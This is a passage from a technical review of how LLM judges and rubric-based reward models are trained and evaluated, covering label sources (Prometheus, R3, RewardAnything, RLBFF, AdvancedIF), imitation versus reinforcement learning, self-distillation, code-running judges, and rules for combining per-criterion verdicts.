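In one early approach, GPT-4 wrote almost all the training data. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *PROMETHEUS*, wrote 50 scoring rubrics and had GPT-4 expand them to 1,000. Each rubric is a single criterion with a description of what each score from 1 to 5 means. For every rubric GPT-4 wrote 20 instructions, and for every instruction five responses, one per score, with feedback to justify the score. The 100,000 examples were spread evenly over the five scores so that the model wouldn't learn to favor one.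 The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-Chat on these examples to write the feedback first and then the score. The resulting model, Prometheus, also takes a reference answer that deserves a 5 as input.

On 45 rubrics, the 13B version's scores correlated at 0.897 with human ratings, about the same as a prompted GPT-4 (0.882) and far above a prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo (0.392). A fairly small open model could therefore learn much of GPT-4's grading from text that GPT-4 wrote.

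These labels can be wrong, though, because GPT-4 wrote each response to match a score given in its prompt instead of grading finished responses. Responses written this way may also differ from each other more obviously than a real policy's good and nearly good responses do. Later results are consistent with this concern. *R3* (Anugraha, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested a 7B successor, Prometheus 2, alongside many other evaluators. Prometheus 2 had the highest rank correlation, 0.79, on a test set that Kim and colleagues had built by the same procedure as their training data. On RM-Bench, it picked the better response only 55.0% of the time, where guessing would get 50%.

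Anugraha and colleagues still relied on a teacher model to train their own evaluator, also called R3, but they checked the teacher's scores against existing labels. They picked a varied set of 20,000 examples from a pool of more than 4 million in 45 public datasets. For ratings of single responses, they reused existing rubrics or had GPT-4.1 mini write new ones. For pairs and yes-or-no questions, they used rubric templates with varied phrasing. DeepSeek-R1 then read each example with its rubric and wrote out its reasoning and a score. The researchers discarded every example whose score differed from the dataset's label and fine-tuned several models on the roughly 14,000 that remained.

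A 14B model scored 83.5 on RM-Bench when trained with rubrics and 76.3 when trained without them, even though many of the rubrics came from templates. The same model did at least as well (84.2) when trained on a smaller version of the dataset, which keeps only the 4,000 harder examples left after removing every example that a prompted Qwen3-4B got right five times in a row.

Checking the teacher's score against the existing label removes many of its errors, but flawed reasoning that reaches the right score by luck still gets through. The 6,000 rejected cases probably include some where DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, some where the old label was wrong, and some where a careful reader could defend either score, so the remaining training data contains few borderline cases.

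For RewardAnything, Yu and colleagues wrote 200 principles by hand, such as one that favors plain language without jargon. They trained the model on 150 and kept the other 50 for RABench, their benchmark for following unfamiliar principles. They used four teacher models instead of one (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3). Each teacher separately scored and ranked a list of responses to the same prompt. An algorithm then looked for the longest list whose order had enough support, for example from three of the four teachers. If three teachers put responses A and B above C but the four split evenly on the order of A and B, the algorithm drops either A or B.

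This gave about 4,000 ranked lists, equivalent to 173,000 pairs. The vote cancels mistakes that only one model makes, but not those that all four share. For example, if all four give credit for advice without a reason, the consensus ranking does too. No human checked the training lists. Here too, responses that are too close to rank tend to drop out.

### Labels from people

People can supply the judgement without filling in a rubric. RLBFF started from HelpSteer3-Feedback, a dataset of 40,821 prompts with two responses each, where up to three annotators had written a paragraph about each response. Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 read each paragraph and list the principles it mentioned. For each principle, the model had to quote the supporting words and then answer yes, no or partially to whether the response satisfied it. For example, a remark that some code lacks inline comments becomes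 "includes inline comments: no".

This produced about 1.2 million principles, most of which the researchers then filtered out.

| What the filter removes or merges | Effect |
|---|---|
| Principles whose quoted evidence doesn't match the feedback | Removes 2.2% |
| "Helpfulness", which describes overall quality | Removes 4.5% |
| Principles that the response meets "partially" | Removes 13.8% |
| Principles with no close match from each of the other annotators | Leaves about 100,000 |
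| Principles with the same meaning from different annotators | Leaves about 33,000 |

The strictest filter by far is the one for agreement. It keeps a principle only if every other annotator named one with an embedding similarity above 0.8. Wang and colleagues also tried a looser threshold of 0.7, which kept 95,000 examples and lowered the scalar model's JudgeBench score from 76.3 to 72.3. A stricter threshold of 0.9 kept 11,000 and gave 73.7. JudgeBench has only a few hundred cases, so chance could explain part of these gaps, but the nearly threefold increase in data at 0.7 didn't help.

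Three volunteers checked 126 extracted principles against the original feedback. A majority accepted both the principle and its yes-or-no answer 88.9% of the time, so about one label in nine may misstate what the annotator wrote. The volunteers agreed with each other only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.447, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

The 33,000 examples use only 1,414 different wordings, and 55% of them are single words such as "clarity". A principle is kept only if every annotator came up with it, which favors qualities that people often comment on and excludes specific observations made by only one annotator. Typical medical rubrics contain specific criteria such as "states that the combination raises bleeding risk", so a model trained on this data has to generalize a long way to apply them.

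Wang and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the data. The scalar version, built on Llama 3.3 70B, outputs an answer immediately. The generative version, built on Qwen3-32B and trained with GRPO, outputs reasoning about the principle before its answer. Both use the log-probability margin between "Yes" and "No" as the score.

| | Scalar | Generative |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, overall | 83.6 | 86.2 |
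| RM-Bench, math | 81.9 | 92.0 |
| RM-Bench, chat | 85.3 | 80.4 |
| JudgeBench, overall | 76.3 | 81.4 |
| JudgeBench, reasoning | 74.5 | 85.7 |
| JudgeBench, knowledge | 74.0 | 74.6 |
| Time per task | Under 0.1 seconds | Over 10 seconds |

The generative version gains most on math and reasoning, where it can work out the answer itself. It does worse on chat and on PrincipleBench, a set of human-labeled pairs that also covers qualities such as clarity and repetition, where it scores 83.8 to the other version's 91.6. Wang and colleagues suspect that a backbone trained to solve math and coding problems overweights correctness regardless of the principle. The two versions also differ in size, backbone and training method, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

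A Qwen3-32B policy trained with the generative version as its reward model rose from 44.0 to 55.6 on Arena Hard v2, where 50 means parity with o3-mini. The same policy trained with a Bradley-Terry model instead reached 47.5.

Human annotation is the most direct source of verdicts and the most laborious. For *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta paid annotators to mark each criterion as met or not met by a response and justify the mark. For a request to recommend hikes, one criterion was that each trail's name appear in a bold, italic and underlined header. The annotator answered no because the headers were bold but neither italic nor underlined. A model can learn this strict reading of compound criteria from such examples.

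The researchers fine-tuned Llama 4 Maverick on these annotations for about 5,000 prompts, then trained it with reinforcement learning on about 14,000. They measured agreement with human verdicts on held-out examples using the F1 score, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are correct with the share of all positive cases it finds.

| Verifier | F1 against human verdicts |
|---|---|
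| Llama 4 Maverick, prompted | 0.515 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.656 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.728 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 0.723 |

Fine-tuning on human verdicts raised a general model's agreement with annotators from poor to the level of o3-mini, a strong reasoning model. But the held-out examples come from the same annotation project as the training data, so the fine-tuned verifier could learn those annotators' conventions and o3-mini couldn't. The two models may not be equally accurate on other people's rubrics. How much of the remaining disagreement with human verdicts is model error also depends on how often two annotators would agree.

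Even training data with human verdicts can lack hard cases. When He et al. built the AdvancedIF benchmark, they avoided prompts with ambiguous intentions and asked for criteria that are easy to check separately. If the verifier's training data followed the same rules, it included few criteria that people would interpret differently.

The table sets the five projects side by side.

| Model | Source of criteria | Source of verdicts | Training | What the labels pass on |
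|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | Researchers, expanded by GPT-4 | GPT-4, writing to a set score | Imitation | GPT-4's idea of each score |
| R3 | Existing rubrics, templates, GPT-4.1 mini | Existing labels that DeepSeek-R1 also reached | Imitation | Errors common to teacher and dataset; few borderline cases |
| RewardAnything | Researchers | Four models in agreement | Reinforcement learning | Errors that the four models share |
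| RLBFF | Human feedback, read by DeepSeek-V3 | The same feedback | Imitation (scalar), reinforcement learning (generative) | Annotators' habits; no partly met criteria |
| AdvancedIF verifier | Expert annotators | Human annotators | Imitation, then reinforcement learning | The annotators' conventions |

### Why reinforcement learning can generalize better than imitation

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same kind of loss as LMUnit's text loss, which weights every token of the finished judgement equally. In one AdvancedIF annotation, the annotator notes that the response includes eight hikes and then answers yes. The verdict is one word out of about seven, so most of the loss concerns the annotator's phrasing. The model also learns to continue from the annotator's words, although it must continue from its own when it judges a new response. TRACT corrects this mismatch.

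Reinforcement learning only scores the outcome. The AdvancedIF verifier writes a justification and a verdict $v_i$ for each of the $d$ criteria in a rubric, and its reward is the share that matches the human verdicts $v_i^*$:

$$R = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \mathbf{1}[v_i = v_i^*].$$

The model can use any reasoning that leads to the right verdict. Suppose a judge in training evaluates the ibuprofen reply on the clinician criterion eight times. In five judgements, it finds the advice to talk to a doctor and answers "met". In the other three, it looks for the reason, finds none and answers "not met", which matches the label. GRPO gives those three an advantage of about 1.29 and the other five about −0.77. Training therefore makes the judge more likely to check both halves of the criterion, a habit that carries over to other compound criteria. Training it to copy one annotator's sentence about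 ibuprofen may not teach this habit.

RewardAnything seems to support this. Its Qwen3-8B backbone matched the consensus order on 71.3% of RABench pairs before training, 81.9% after GRPO, and 62.3% after supervised fine-tuning on the same data. Yu and colleagues conclude that imitation leads the model to memorize.

Another explanation is that the fine-tuned model stopped reasoning. The training examples, as Yu and colleagues describe them, contain scores and rankings but no reasoning. When they turned off reasoning in the finished RewardAnything model, its accuracy fell to 73.9%. R3's 14B version also did worse without reasoning. Trained on labels without DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, it scored 71.2 on RM-Bench, ten points below the backbone before fine-tuning. When it was trained to imitate the reasoning as well, it scored 83.5.

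R3 gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning when it had good reasoning to imitate. On the full 14,000 examples, reinforcement learning scored 83.8 on RM-Bench and 89.7 on RewardBench, compared with 83.5 and 90.2 for imitation. It took about 112 GPU hours, while imitation took 8. Anugraha and colleagues also tried imitation on 7,000 examples followed by reinforcement learning on 7,000, and the second stage raised the RM-Bench score only from 75.6 to 75.7.

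The AdvancedIF results don't show whether reinforcement learning itself works better than imitation, because the reinforcement learning stage also used a broader set of prompts. Nobody trained a verifier by imitation on all of that data for comparison. The most likely interpretation of the three projects is that reinforcement learning helps most when developers have trustworthy verdicts but no good reasoning to go with them, as with terse human annotations and bare rankings. If a stronger model can supply the reasoning, and developers have labels to check it against, imitation provides most of the benefit with a fraction of the resources.

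The reward's design also affects accuracy. In RewardAnything, 15% of the reward is for format, including visible reasoning, valid output and scores that match the ranking. The other 85% is for accuracy and depends on the size of each mistake. If the reference scores for responses A, B and C are 5, 2 and 1, ranking B above A lowers the reward more than ranking C above B. Scores close to the reference earn partial credit. When Yu and colleagues rewarded only exact matches, accuracy fell from 81.9% to 78.2%, probably because exact matches are rare early in training, which leaves the model little to learn from. Removing the format reward instead lowered accuracy to 78.5%.

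### What a reward for the verdict leaves untaught

Suppose one of the three correct judgements of the ibuprofen reply had answered "not met" because the reply was too short. It would get the same advantage of 1.29 as a judgement that cited the missing reason. An outcome-only reward gives every token in a judgement the same credit, so it reinforces sound and unsound arguments equally when both reach the correct verdict. Over many examples, the unsound argument should lead to wrong verdicts more often and become less common, but that is a slow and indirect way for a model to learn what a criterion means.

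*Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies a version of this problem in judges that compare two responses and choose their own criteria. It distinguishes choosing the criteria from applying them. On a math problem, the obvious criterion is correctness, and the hard part is checking it. On an open-ended request, a judge can apply a criterion correctly and still pick the wrong response because that criterion wasn't the one that mattered. Rewarding a judge for the right verdict doesn't show whether a mistake came from choosing the criteria or from applying them.

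Annotators often do say. In HelpSteer3-Preference, each preference comes with a sentence or two that explains it. Hong and colleagues used these explanations through self-distillation, in which one model plays both student and teacher. The student compares the responses and writes a judgement. The teacher is the same model with the annotator's explanation $z$ added to its prompt. At each position $t$ in the student's text, both have a probability distribution over the next token, and training moves the student's toward the teacher's:

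$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SD}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big)\right].$$

Here $s_t$ is the student's input and its output so far, and KL measures how far apart the two distributions are. The student is never given the explanation, so it has to learn to anticipate it.

Much of the extra credit goes to the tokens where the judge picks its criteria. In 102 sample judgements, the passages that name and define criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but accounted for 44.4% of the total difference between student and teacher. The names alone made up 0.4% of the tokens and accounted for 11.1% of the difference.

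The explanation changes the teacher's predictions in two ways. When an annotator wrote that a response "correctly includes" something, the teacher put 97% of its probability on "Correctness" as the next criterion, while the student was torn between several. Hong and colleagues call this sharpening. In another case the student was 83% sure of "Originality" for a story. The annotator had stressed verifiable facts, and the teacher spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". This is spreading. The researchers measure the change as a difference in entropy $H$, which is higher when the probability is more spread out:

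$$\Delta H_t = H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t)\big) - H\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t, z)\big).$$

They guessed that sharpening teaches the student to memorize particular words, while spreading keeps several suitable criteria available. So they dropped the 70% of positions with the highest $\Delta H_t$ and trained on the rest. The table shows accuracy for judges built on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, rewards only the final verdict.

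| Training | RM-Bench, chat | RewardBench 2, factuality | RewardBench 2, math | Average of both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dr. GRPO | 74.1 | 71.8 | 87.4 | 80.3 |
| Self-distillation, all positions | 76.7 | 78.5 | 81.4 | 80.2 |
| Self-distillation, selected positions | 80.5 | 79.2 | 84.2 | 82.5 |

Self-distillation does better on chat and factuality and worse on RewardBench 2's math questions, as one would expect if it mainly teaches a model which criteria to choose. When training uses all positions, the gains and losses cancel out. The evidence supports the selection rule fairly well, since keeping a random 30% of positions gave an average of only 79.6, and keeping the 30% with the highest $\Delta H_t$ gave 79.2. The memorization explanation is less certain, but it is supported by the fact that judges trained with the selection rule used a wider range of criteria than those trained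 on all positions.

When Hong and colleagues replaced the annotators' explanations with rubrics written by Claude Opus 4.8, which were almost eight times as long, a 4B judge's average score fell from 79.0 to 77.7. The annotators' explanations directly state what decided the preference, while a full rubric adds criteria that didn't affect it.

A criterion-conditioned model is given its criterion, so it has less to choose, but it still has to interpret the wording. A note such as "never explains why the patient should see a doctor" shows which half of the clinician criterion the reply missed, while the verdict "not met" does not. AdvancedIF's annotators wrote justifications of this kind. Self-distillation might make better use of them than imitation does, but this is a conjecture because Hong and colleagues tested only judges that compare pairs.

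### Judges that gather evidence

Some criteria are better checked with code than with improved reasoning. For example, one test prompt asks for a response in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. Language models read tokens rather than letters and count badly, while a one-line program counts correctly every time.

Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a 4B judge called ReVeR that can write and run Python. A separate 4B model first writes a rubric from the instruction alone. The judge takes one response at a time, identifies which criteria a program can check, such as word counts, forbidden terms or arithmetic, and runs those checks. It then scores every criterion, using 0 or 1 for strict rules and 0 to 100 for matters of degree. On the prompt about the letter p, one response had 16 and the other 13. ReVeR counted them and chose the right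 response in all six runs. Rubric-ARM, a fine-tuned judge that compares pairs without running code, had the same rule in its rubric and chose the wrong response every time.

ReVeR's judge was trained to imitate DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which wrote a rubric for each of 41,388 prompts and judged two responses separately, without being shown which one people or earlier labelers had preferred. Liu and Wang kept a prompt only if DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the preferred response a higher total score. They hid the preference because a model that is shown the answer can write a justification to fit it, and the judge, which won't be shown the answer, can't learn to judge from such text.

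The table gives accuracy on pairs of responses from two instruction-following benchmarks, IFEval and IFBench. TIR-Judge, an earlier judge, also runs code but learned to do so through reinforcement learning.

| Judge | IFEval pairs | IFBench pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, prompted to follow ReVeR's procedure | 70.7 | 61.9 |
| ReVeR, 4B | 81.4 | 73.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the teacher | 82.2 | 73.4 |
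| TIR-Judge, 4B | 78.9 | 65.8 |
| TIR-Judge, 8B | 83.0 | 68.4 |

Access to Python isn't enough, since the untrained model had it too. After training, the student nearly matches its teacher on both sets. Imitation is also competitive with TIR-Judge's reinforcement learning, although the two judges have different backbones and only ReVeR gives a verdict on each criterion. Programs don't help with every kind of judgment, though. On the Focus subset of RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge recognizes good, on-topic answers, ReVeR scored 75.3, while the 8-billion-parameter Rubric-ARM scored 89.4.

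The filter on the teacher's judgements rejected 27% of the prompts. In about three-quarters of those, the teacher had scored the non-preferred response higher. In a fifth, it had scored the two equally, so the training set contains no pairs with tied scores. The filter also lets wrong verdicts through because it checks only which response has the higher total. Suppose both replies about ibuprofen give unexplained advice, but only the preferred one mentions bleeding. If the teacher wrongly passes both on the clinician criterion, the preferred reply still scores higher, and two wrong verdicts enter the training set.

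Liu and Wang used reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the rubrics. It earned a reward whenever its rubric led the judge to score the preferred response higher. ReVeR's average accuracy over eleven test sets rose from 68.1 to 69.1, but on instruction-following prompts, the rubrics' overlap with those of human experts fell from an F1 of 46.3 to 38.1. A tie between the two responses earns no reward, and strict rules produce more ties than graded scores do, so the model wrote fewer strict rules and more principles. Many of the expert criteria it stopped covering were explicit requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. The principles it wrote in their place named generic qualities such as accuracy.

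## Should criteria be judged separately, and how are the verdicts combined?

Developers have to choose how many criteria the judge reads at a time and how to combine its verdicts into one reward. The two choices are linked, because under some rules for combining verdicts, a single wrong verdict can determine the whole reward.

### One criterion per call, or the whole rubric at once

A judge can check the ibuprofen reply against its three criteria in three separate calls or all in one. The single call uses less compute, but one verdict may influence the next. In human raters this is known as the halo effect, where a good impression on one quality raises the ratings for the others. A language model also writes its verdicts in order, so its verdict on the clinician criterion depends partly on the "met" it has just written for bleeding risk.

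Judging each criterion in a separate call prevents the verdict on one from influencing the verdict on another. In *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, the judge applies 15 criteria in 15 independent calls, so it can't excuse a failure on one because of a success on another. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, made separate calls the default in their open-source evaluation framework for similar reasons. But every call still includes the whole response, so the judge's general impression of it can affect all the verdicts even when the calls are separate.

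*RubricEval* measured how much it helps to judge each criterion in a separate call. It has 3,486 cases, each with an instruction, a real response and one criterion. Models supplied the reference verdicts. Four models first judged whole checklists, and *RubricEval* dropped every criterion on which all four agreed. The same models then judged the remaining criteria one at a time, and the cases on which they now agreed became the easy subset. o3 and DeepSeek-R1 judged the rest after reading the four models' reasons, and the cases on which these two agreed became the hard subset. Human annotators checked 160 of the cases and agreed with the reference verdict in 85.0% of them.

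The scores are balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and on unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%. GPT-4o, a popular prompted judge, scored 84.41% on the easy subset but 55.97% on the hard one. Newer prompted judges vary widely on the hard subset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 55.65%, GPT-5.1 72.28% and Gemini 3 Pro 83.04%. o3, which had helped set the labels, scored highest at 84.81%.

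On a sample from both subsets, separate calls and explicit reasoning each improved accuracy:

| Judging method | Qwen2.5-32B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole checklist, no reasoning | 61.0 | 63.4 |
| Whole checklist, with reasoning | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| One criterion, no reasoning | 69.0 | 75.5 |
| One criterion, with reasoning | 77.4 | 82.2 |

Judging each criterion in a separate call, with reasoning, also brought the judges' pass rates closer together. When three models judged the same policy's responses against the whole checklist at once, without reasoning, the share of criteria they passed ranged from 55% to 80% across models. With separate calls and reasoning, it ranged from 62% to 74%.

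However, the benchmark favors judging each criterion in a separate call. It contains only criteria on which judging the whole checklist at once had produced disagreement, and separate judging supplied the labels for the easy ones.

Newer judges show much less difference between judging criteria separately and judging them together. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared verdicts from prompted versions of GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with human labels on about 5,000 pairs of a response and a criterion. Three judges on nine test sets gave 27 comparisons between the two methods. In 16 of them the accuracies were within five points of each other, and seven were inconclusive. In the other four, reading the whole rubric raised the accuracy of Luna and Gemini by about six points on learners' essays, but lowered Luna's by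 5.3 points on long-form answers and Gemini's by 4.5 points on HelpSteer2.

Two methods can have similar accuracy and still disagree on many individual verdicts. Luna gave different verdicts under the two methods for 24.3% of the pairs. Some of that difference is random, because 13.8% of its verdicts changed when the researchers repeated identical whole-rubric requests on a smaller sample.

The two sets of results probably differ because Rao and Callison-Burch used newer models and didn't select cases for disagreement. Rubric length may also matter, since Rao and Callison-Burch's rubrics averaged about five criteria, while nearly two-thirds of RubricEval's cases come from AdvancedIF, where the average is six to ten. So there is little reason to expect separate calls to be more accurate with a current model and a short rubric, but they are a safer choice with an older judge or a long rubric.

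In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, judging each criterion in a separate call took 4.9 times as many requests as judging them together, but cost only about 1.8 times as much for Luna and Gemini, probably because a judge has to reason about every criterion either way.

Judging criteria separately can also make little difference to the trained policy. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a prompted judge to compare responses in pairs on each criterion. Eight responses make 28 pairs, so a rubric with four criteria needs 112 calls. The resulting policy averaged 63.02 on four benchmarks of open-ended tasks. With one call per pair, the policy averaged 62.23 and the judge used 74% fewer tokens. The same model was the judge in training and on the benchmarks, so these scores partly measure how well the policy learned to produce responses that this model rates highly.

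Fine-tuned verifiers often read the whole rubric at once, as the AdvancedIF verifier does. In *Think-with-Rubrics*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to work this way for efficiency. Fine-tuning raised its accuracy against their dataset's reference labels from 86.3% to 93.2%, but they didn't test the same verifier on single criteria. A verifier should probably be trained in the format it will use, since some of Xie and colleagues' models got worse at judging single criteria after being fine-tuned on whole rubrics.

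### Yes or no, or a scale

A judge can match a reference label more easily when the label is yes or no than when it is a grade. Autorubric tested prompted Gemini 3 Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. The model matched the reference label 87.0% of the time on factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness, it matched exactly only 38–58% of the time but was within one step 85–93% of the time. This doesn't show that the graded verdicts were less informative, because a scale gives a judge more ways to miss narrowly. On a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and counts small misses less, naturalness, a graded criterion, scored 0.72, while factual accuracy scored 0.64 on the yes-or-no version.

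Judges can also use a scale differently from people. On the learners' essays, Luna's grades matched the human ones only 14.1% of the time when it judged one criterion per call, and they were 1.28 levels too low on average. A constant offset like this does little harm in training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. An equally harsh yes-or-no judge can do more harm, because it fails borderline responses along with bad ones. But not all errors on a scale are constant. On HelpSteer2, a predictor that ignored the response matched the human grade 60.0% of the time, while the three prompted judges matched it only 39–55% of the time.

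Describing each score level in words can help. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that adding these descriptions raised the correlation between the fine-tuned 70B LMUnit's scores and human ratings from 0.61 to 0.66 on BiGGen Bench, but lowered it slightly on FLASK, from 0.67 to 0.66. Adding a reference answer as well raised the correlation to 0.68 on BiGGen Bench and 0.72 on FLASK.

For the clinician criterion, a three-level scale could have "gives the advice without a reason" as its middle level. Developers could instead split the criterion into two yes-or-no criteria, one for the advice and one for the reason. They could then weight each half separately and see which one is missing, but the rubric would be longer.

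### A few broad criteria, or many narrow ones

Narrow criteria help only if they are well chosen. Saad-Falcon and colleagues used the fine-tuned model LMUnit to score RewardBench responses against two sets of tests. The first set was eight general tests, such as whether the response is helpful and whether its facts are correct. The second was eight tests that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for each query. The table shows how often LMUnit scored the better response higher on half of the benchmark.

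| Tests | First test only | All eight, equal weights | All eight, adjusted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 91.6 | 91.0 | 93.4 |
| Query-specific | 84.8 | 81.8 | 83.3 |

The general tests did better throughout. With equal weights, eight tests did worse than one in both rows. The best result came from learning the general tests' weights from preferences in the other half of the benchmark, separately for each section. Query-specific tests change with every query, so their weights can't be learned this way. The researchers instead gave each test 80% of the weight of the one before it, which recovered about half of the loss.

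Query-specific tests can work well when people write them. In a separate study with 15 annotators and 20 queries, experienced annotators wrote four to eight tests for each query. Annotators who answered these tests before choosing the better response agreed with each other 86% of the time, versus 71% for those who only chose. The weakness in the RewardBench experiment may therefore come from the tests Claude wrote rather than from narrow tests in general.

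Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, developed a way to write better ones, called recursive rubric decomposition:

1. A language model reads the task and eight sample responses and proposes criteria.
2. If more than two of the responses meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer ones.
3. A filter removes criteria that favor a response from a weak model over one from a strong model, and another removes near-duplicates.
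4. The process repeats until the filters have rejected a set number of proposals, 15 in the experiments.

On JudgeBench, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. The table gives the accuracy of prompted GPT-4o on 350 response pairs.

| Criteria | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 55.6 |
| Written from the task alone | 42.9 |
| Written with sample responses in view | 66.8 |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0 |
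| Recursive decomposition, correlation-aware weights | 73.3 |

Poor criteria were worse than none. Most of the improvement came from showing the model some responses before it wrote the criteria. The last step, from 70.0 to 73.3, is a difference of about 12 pairs.

The correlation-aware weights address double counting, which filters can't fully remove. Let $\mu$ record how strongly each criterion points to the better response, $\Sigma$ the covariance of the criteria's errors, and $w$ their weights. Under some assumptions about the errors, the chance of choosing the wrong response has the bound

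$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right).$$

A second criterion about bleeding adds to the numerator, but if it tends to be wrong whenever the first is, it adds more to the denominator. Without labels, $\mu$ is unknown, so the method uses only the correlations and sets $w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\mathbf{1}$. If three criteria have equal variances, and two have a correlation of 0.8 while the third is unrelated to both, the weights are about 0.75, 0.75 and 1.

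The splitting rule favors criteria that separate responses, which aren't always the ones that matter most. Nearly every decent reply will state that ibuprofen raises the risk of bleeding for someone on a blood thinner, so the method would split that criterion further. The weak-model filter discards a valid criterion whenever the weaker model happens to do better on it.

### Adding up the points, or requiring all of them

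A weighted sum can give the same reward to very different responses. With the ibuprofen rubric, a reply that warns about bleeding but digresses into the history of aspirin gets 3/6. A reply that never mentions bleeding but says "Ask your doctor first, who can suggest a safer painkiller" also gets 3/6, with 2 points for the explained advice and 1 for staying on topic. GRPO then gives both replies the same advantage.

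An all-or-nothing rule gives a reward of 1 if a response meets every criterion and 0 otherwise. Both of those replies would get 0. A mixture averages the all-or-nothing reward with the share of criteria met.

A wrong verdict also has different effects under different rules. The table uses the four replies from the GRPO example above, which score 6/6, 4/6, 3/6 and 1/6. It gives the advantage of one reply at a time under each rule, with the weighted score as the partial credit in the mixture.

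| Rule | Unexplained advice, judged correctly | Unexplained advice, wrongly passed | Complete reply, wrongly failed on the clinician criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| All-or-nothing | -0.58 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Mixture | -0.24 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

When the verdicts are right, summing them makes the half-finished reply more likely, while the all-or-nothing rule makes it less likely, which is the argument for the stricter rule. But under that rule, one lenient verdict moves the same reply from a penalty to the full reward. If one harsh verdict fails the complete reply, every reply in the group gets a reward of 0 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

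Under all-or-nothing scoring, a perfect response is less likely to get full marks when the rubric is longer. If a verifier is right on each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, a perfect response gets full marks 66% of the time with eight criteria and 36% of the time with twenty. However, a wrong verdict on one criterion doesn't change the score if the response is also marked as failing another.

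He et al. compared the three rules by training Llama 4 Maverick with their fine-tuned verifier. The scores are the percentage of AdvancedIF responses that met every criterion, as judged by a prompted o3-mini.

| Reward | Complex instructions | Earlier turns | System prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
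| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |
| Mixture | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 52.8 (printed as 55.7) |

The paper lists an average of 55.7 for the mixture, but its three columns average about 52.8. The first column is also 55.7, so the listed average may be a copying error. He and colleagues describe the mixture as falling between the other two rules, but with the corrected average it ranks last.

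All-or-nothing reward has the highest average, but the benchmark also uses all-or-nothing scoring, which favors a policy trained on the same rule. Rewarding the share of criteria met worked much better on instructions from earlier turns, the largest category. Weighting every prompt equally would shrink the all-or-nothing lead from 4.5 points to about 2. The results support all-or-nothing reward for tasks where a response that breaks one instruction is a failure. They are weaker evidence for using it in medical advice, where a reply that gives a clear warning but omits an explanation is still better than a useless one.

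### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replaced the sum with a method from educational testing. Item response theory estimates a student's ability from the questions the student got right, taking into account that some questions are harder or more revealing than others. Here each response is a student and each criterion a question. Response $i$ has an unknown quality $z_i$, and criterion $j$ has two parameters, a difficulty $b_j$ and a discrimination $a_j$. The probability that the response meets the criterion is

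$$P_{ij} = \Phi\big(a_j(z_i - b_j)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 at zero. A response whose quality equals the criterion's difficulty therefore has a 50% chance of meeting it. The higher the discrimination, the more sharply the criterion separates responses above that level from those below it. A small network predicts both parameters from the prompt and the criterion's text, and it keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes.

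The reward is the quality that best explains all the verdicts $G_{ij}$, which are 1 for met and 0 for unmet:

$$\hat{z}_i = \arg\max_z \left[\sum_j \Big(G_{ij}\log P_j(z) + (1-G_{ij})\log\big(1-P_j(z)\big)\Big) - \frac{z^2}{2\sigma^2}\right].$$

The last term pulls the estimate toward zero when the evidence is thin.

Suppose that warning about bleeding and staying on topic are easy ($b=-1$), that explained advice is hard ($b=1$), and that $a$ and $\sigma$ are 1. The reply with the warning and the digression scores about -0.61, and the reply with the explained advice but no warning scores about 0.10. The method breaks the tie in favor of the reply that omits the bleeding risk because it ignores the rubric's weights of 3 and 2. It measures how informative a verdict is about overall quality, which can differ from how much the criterion matters to the patient.

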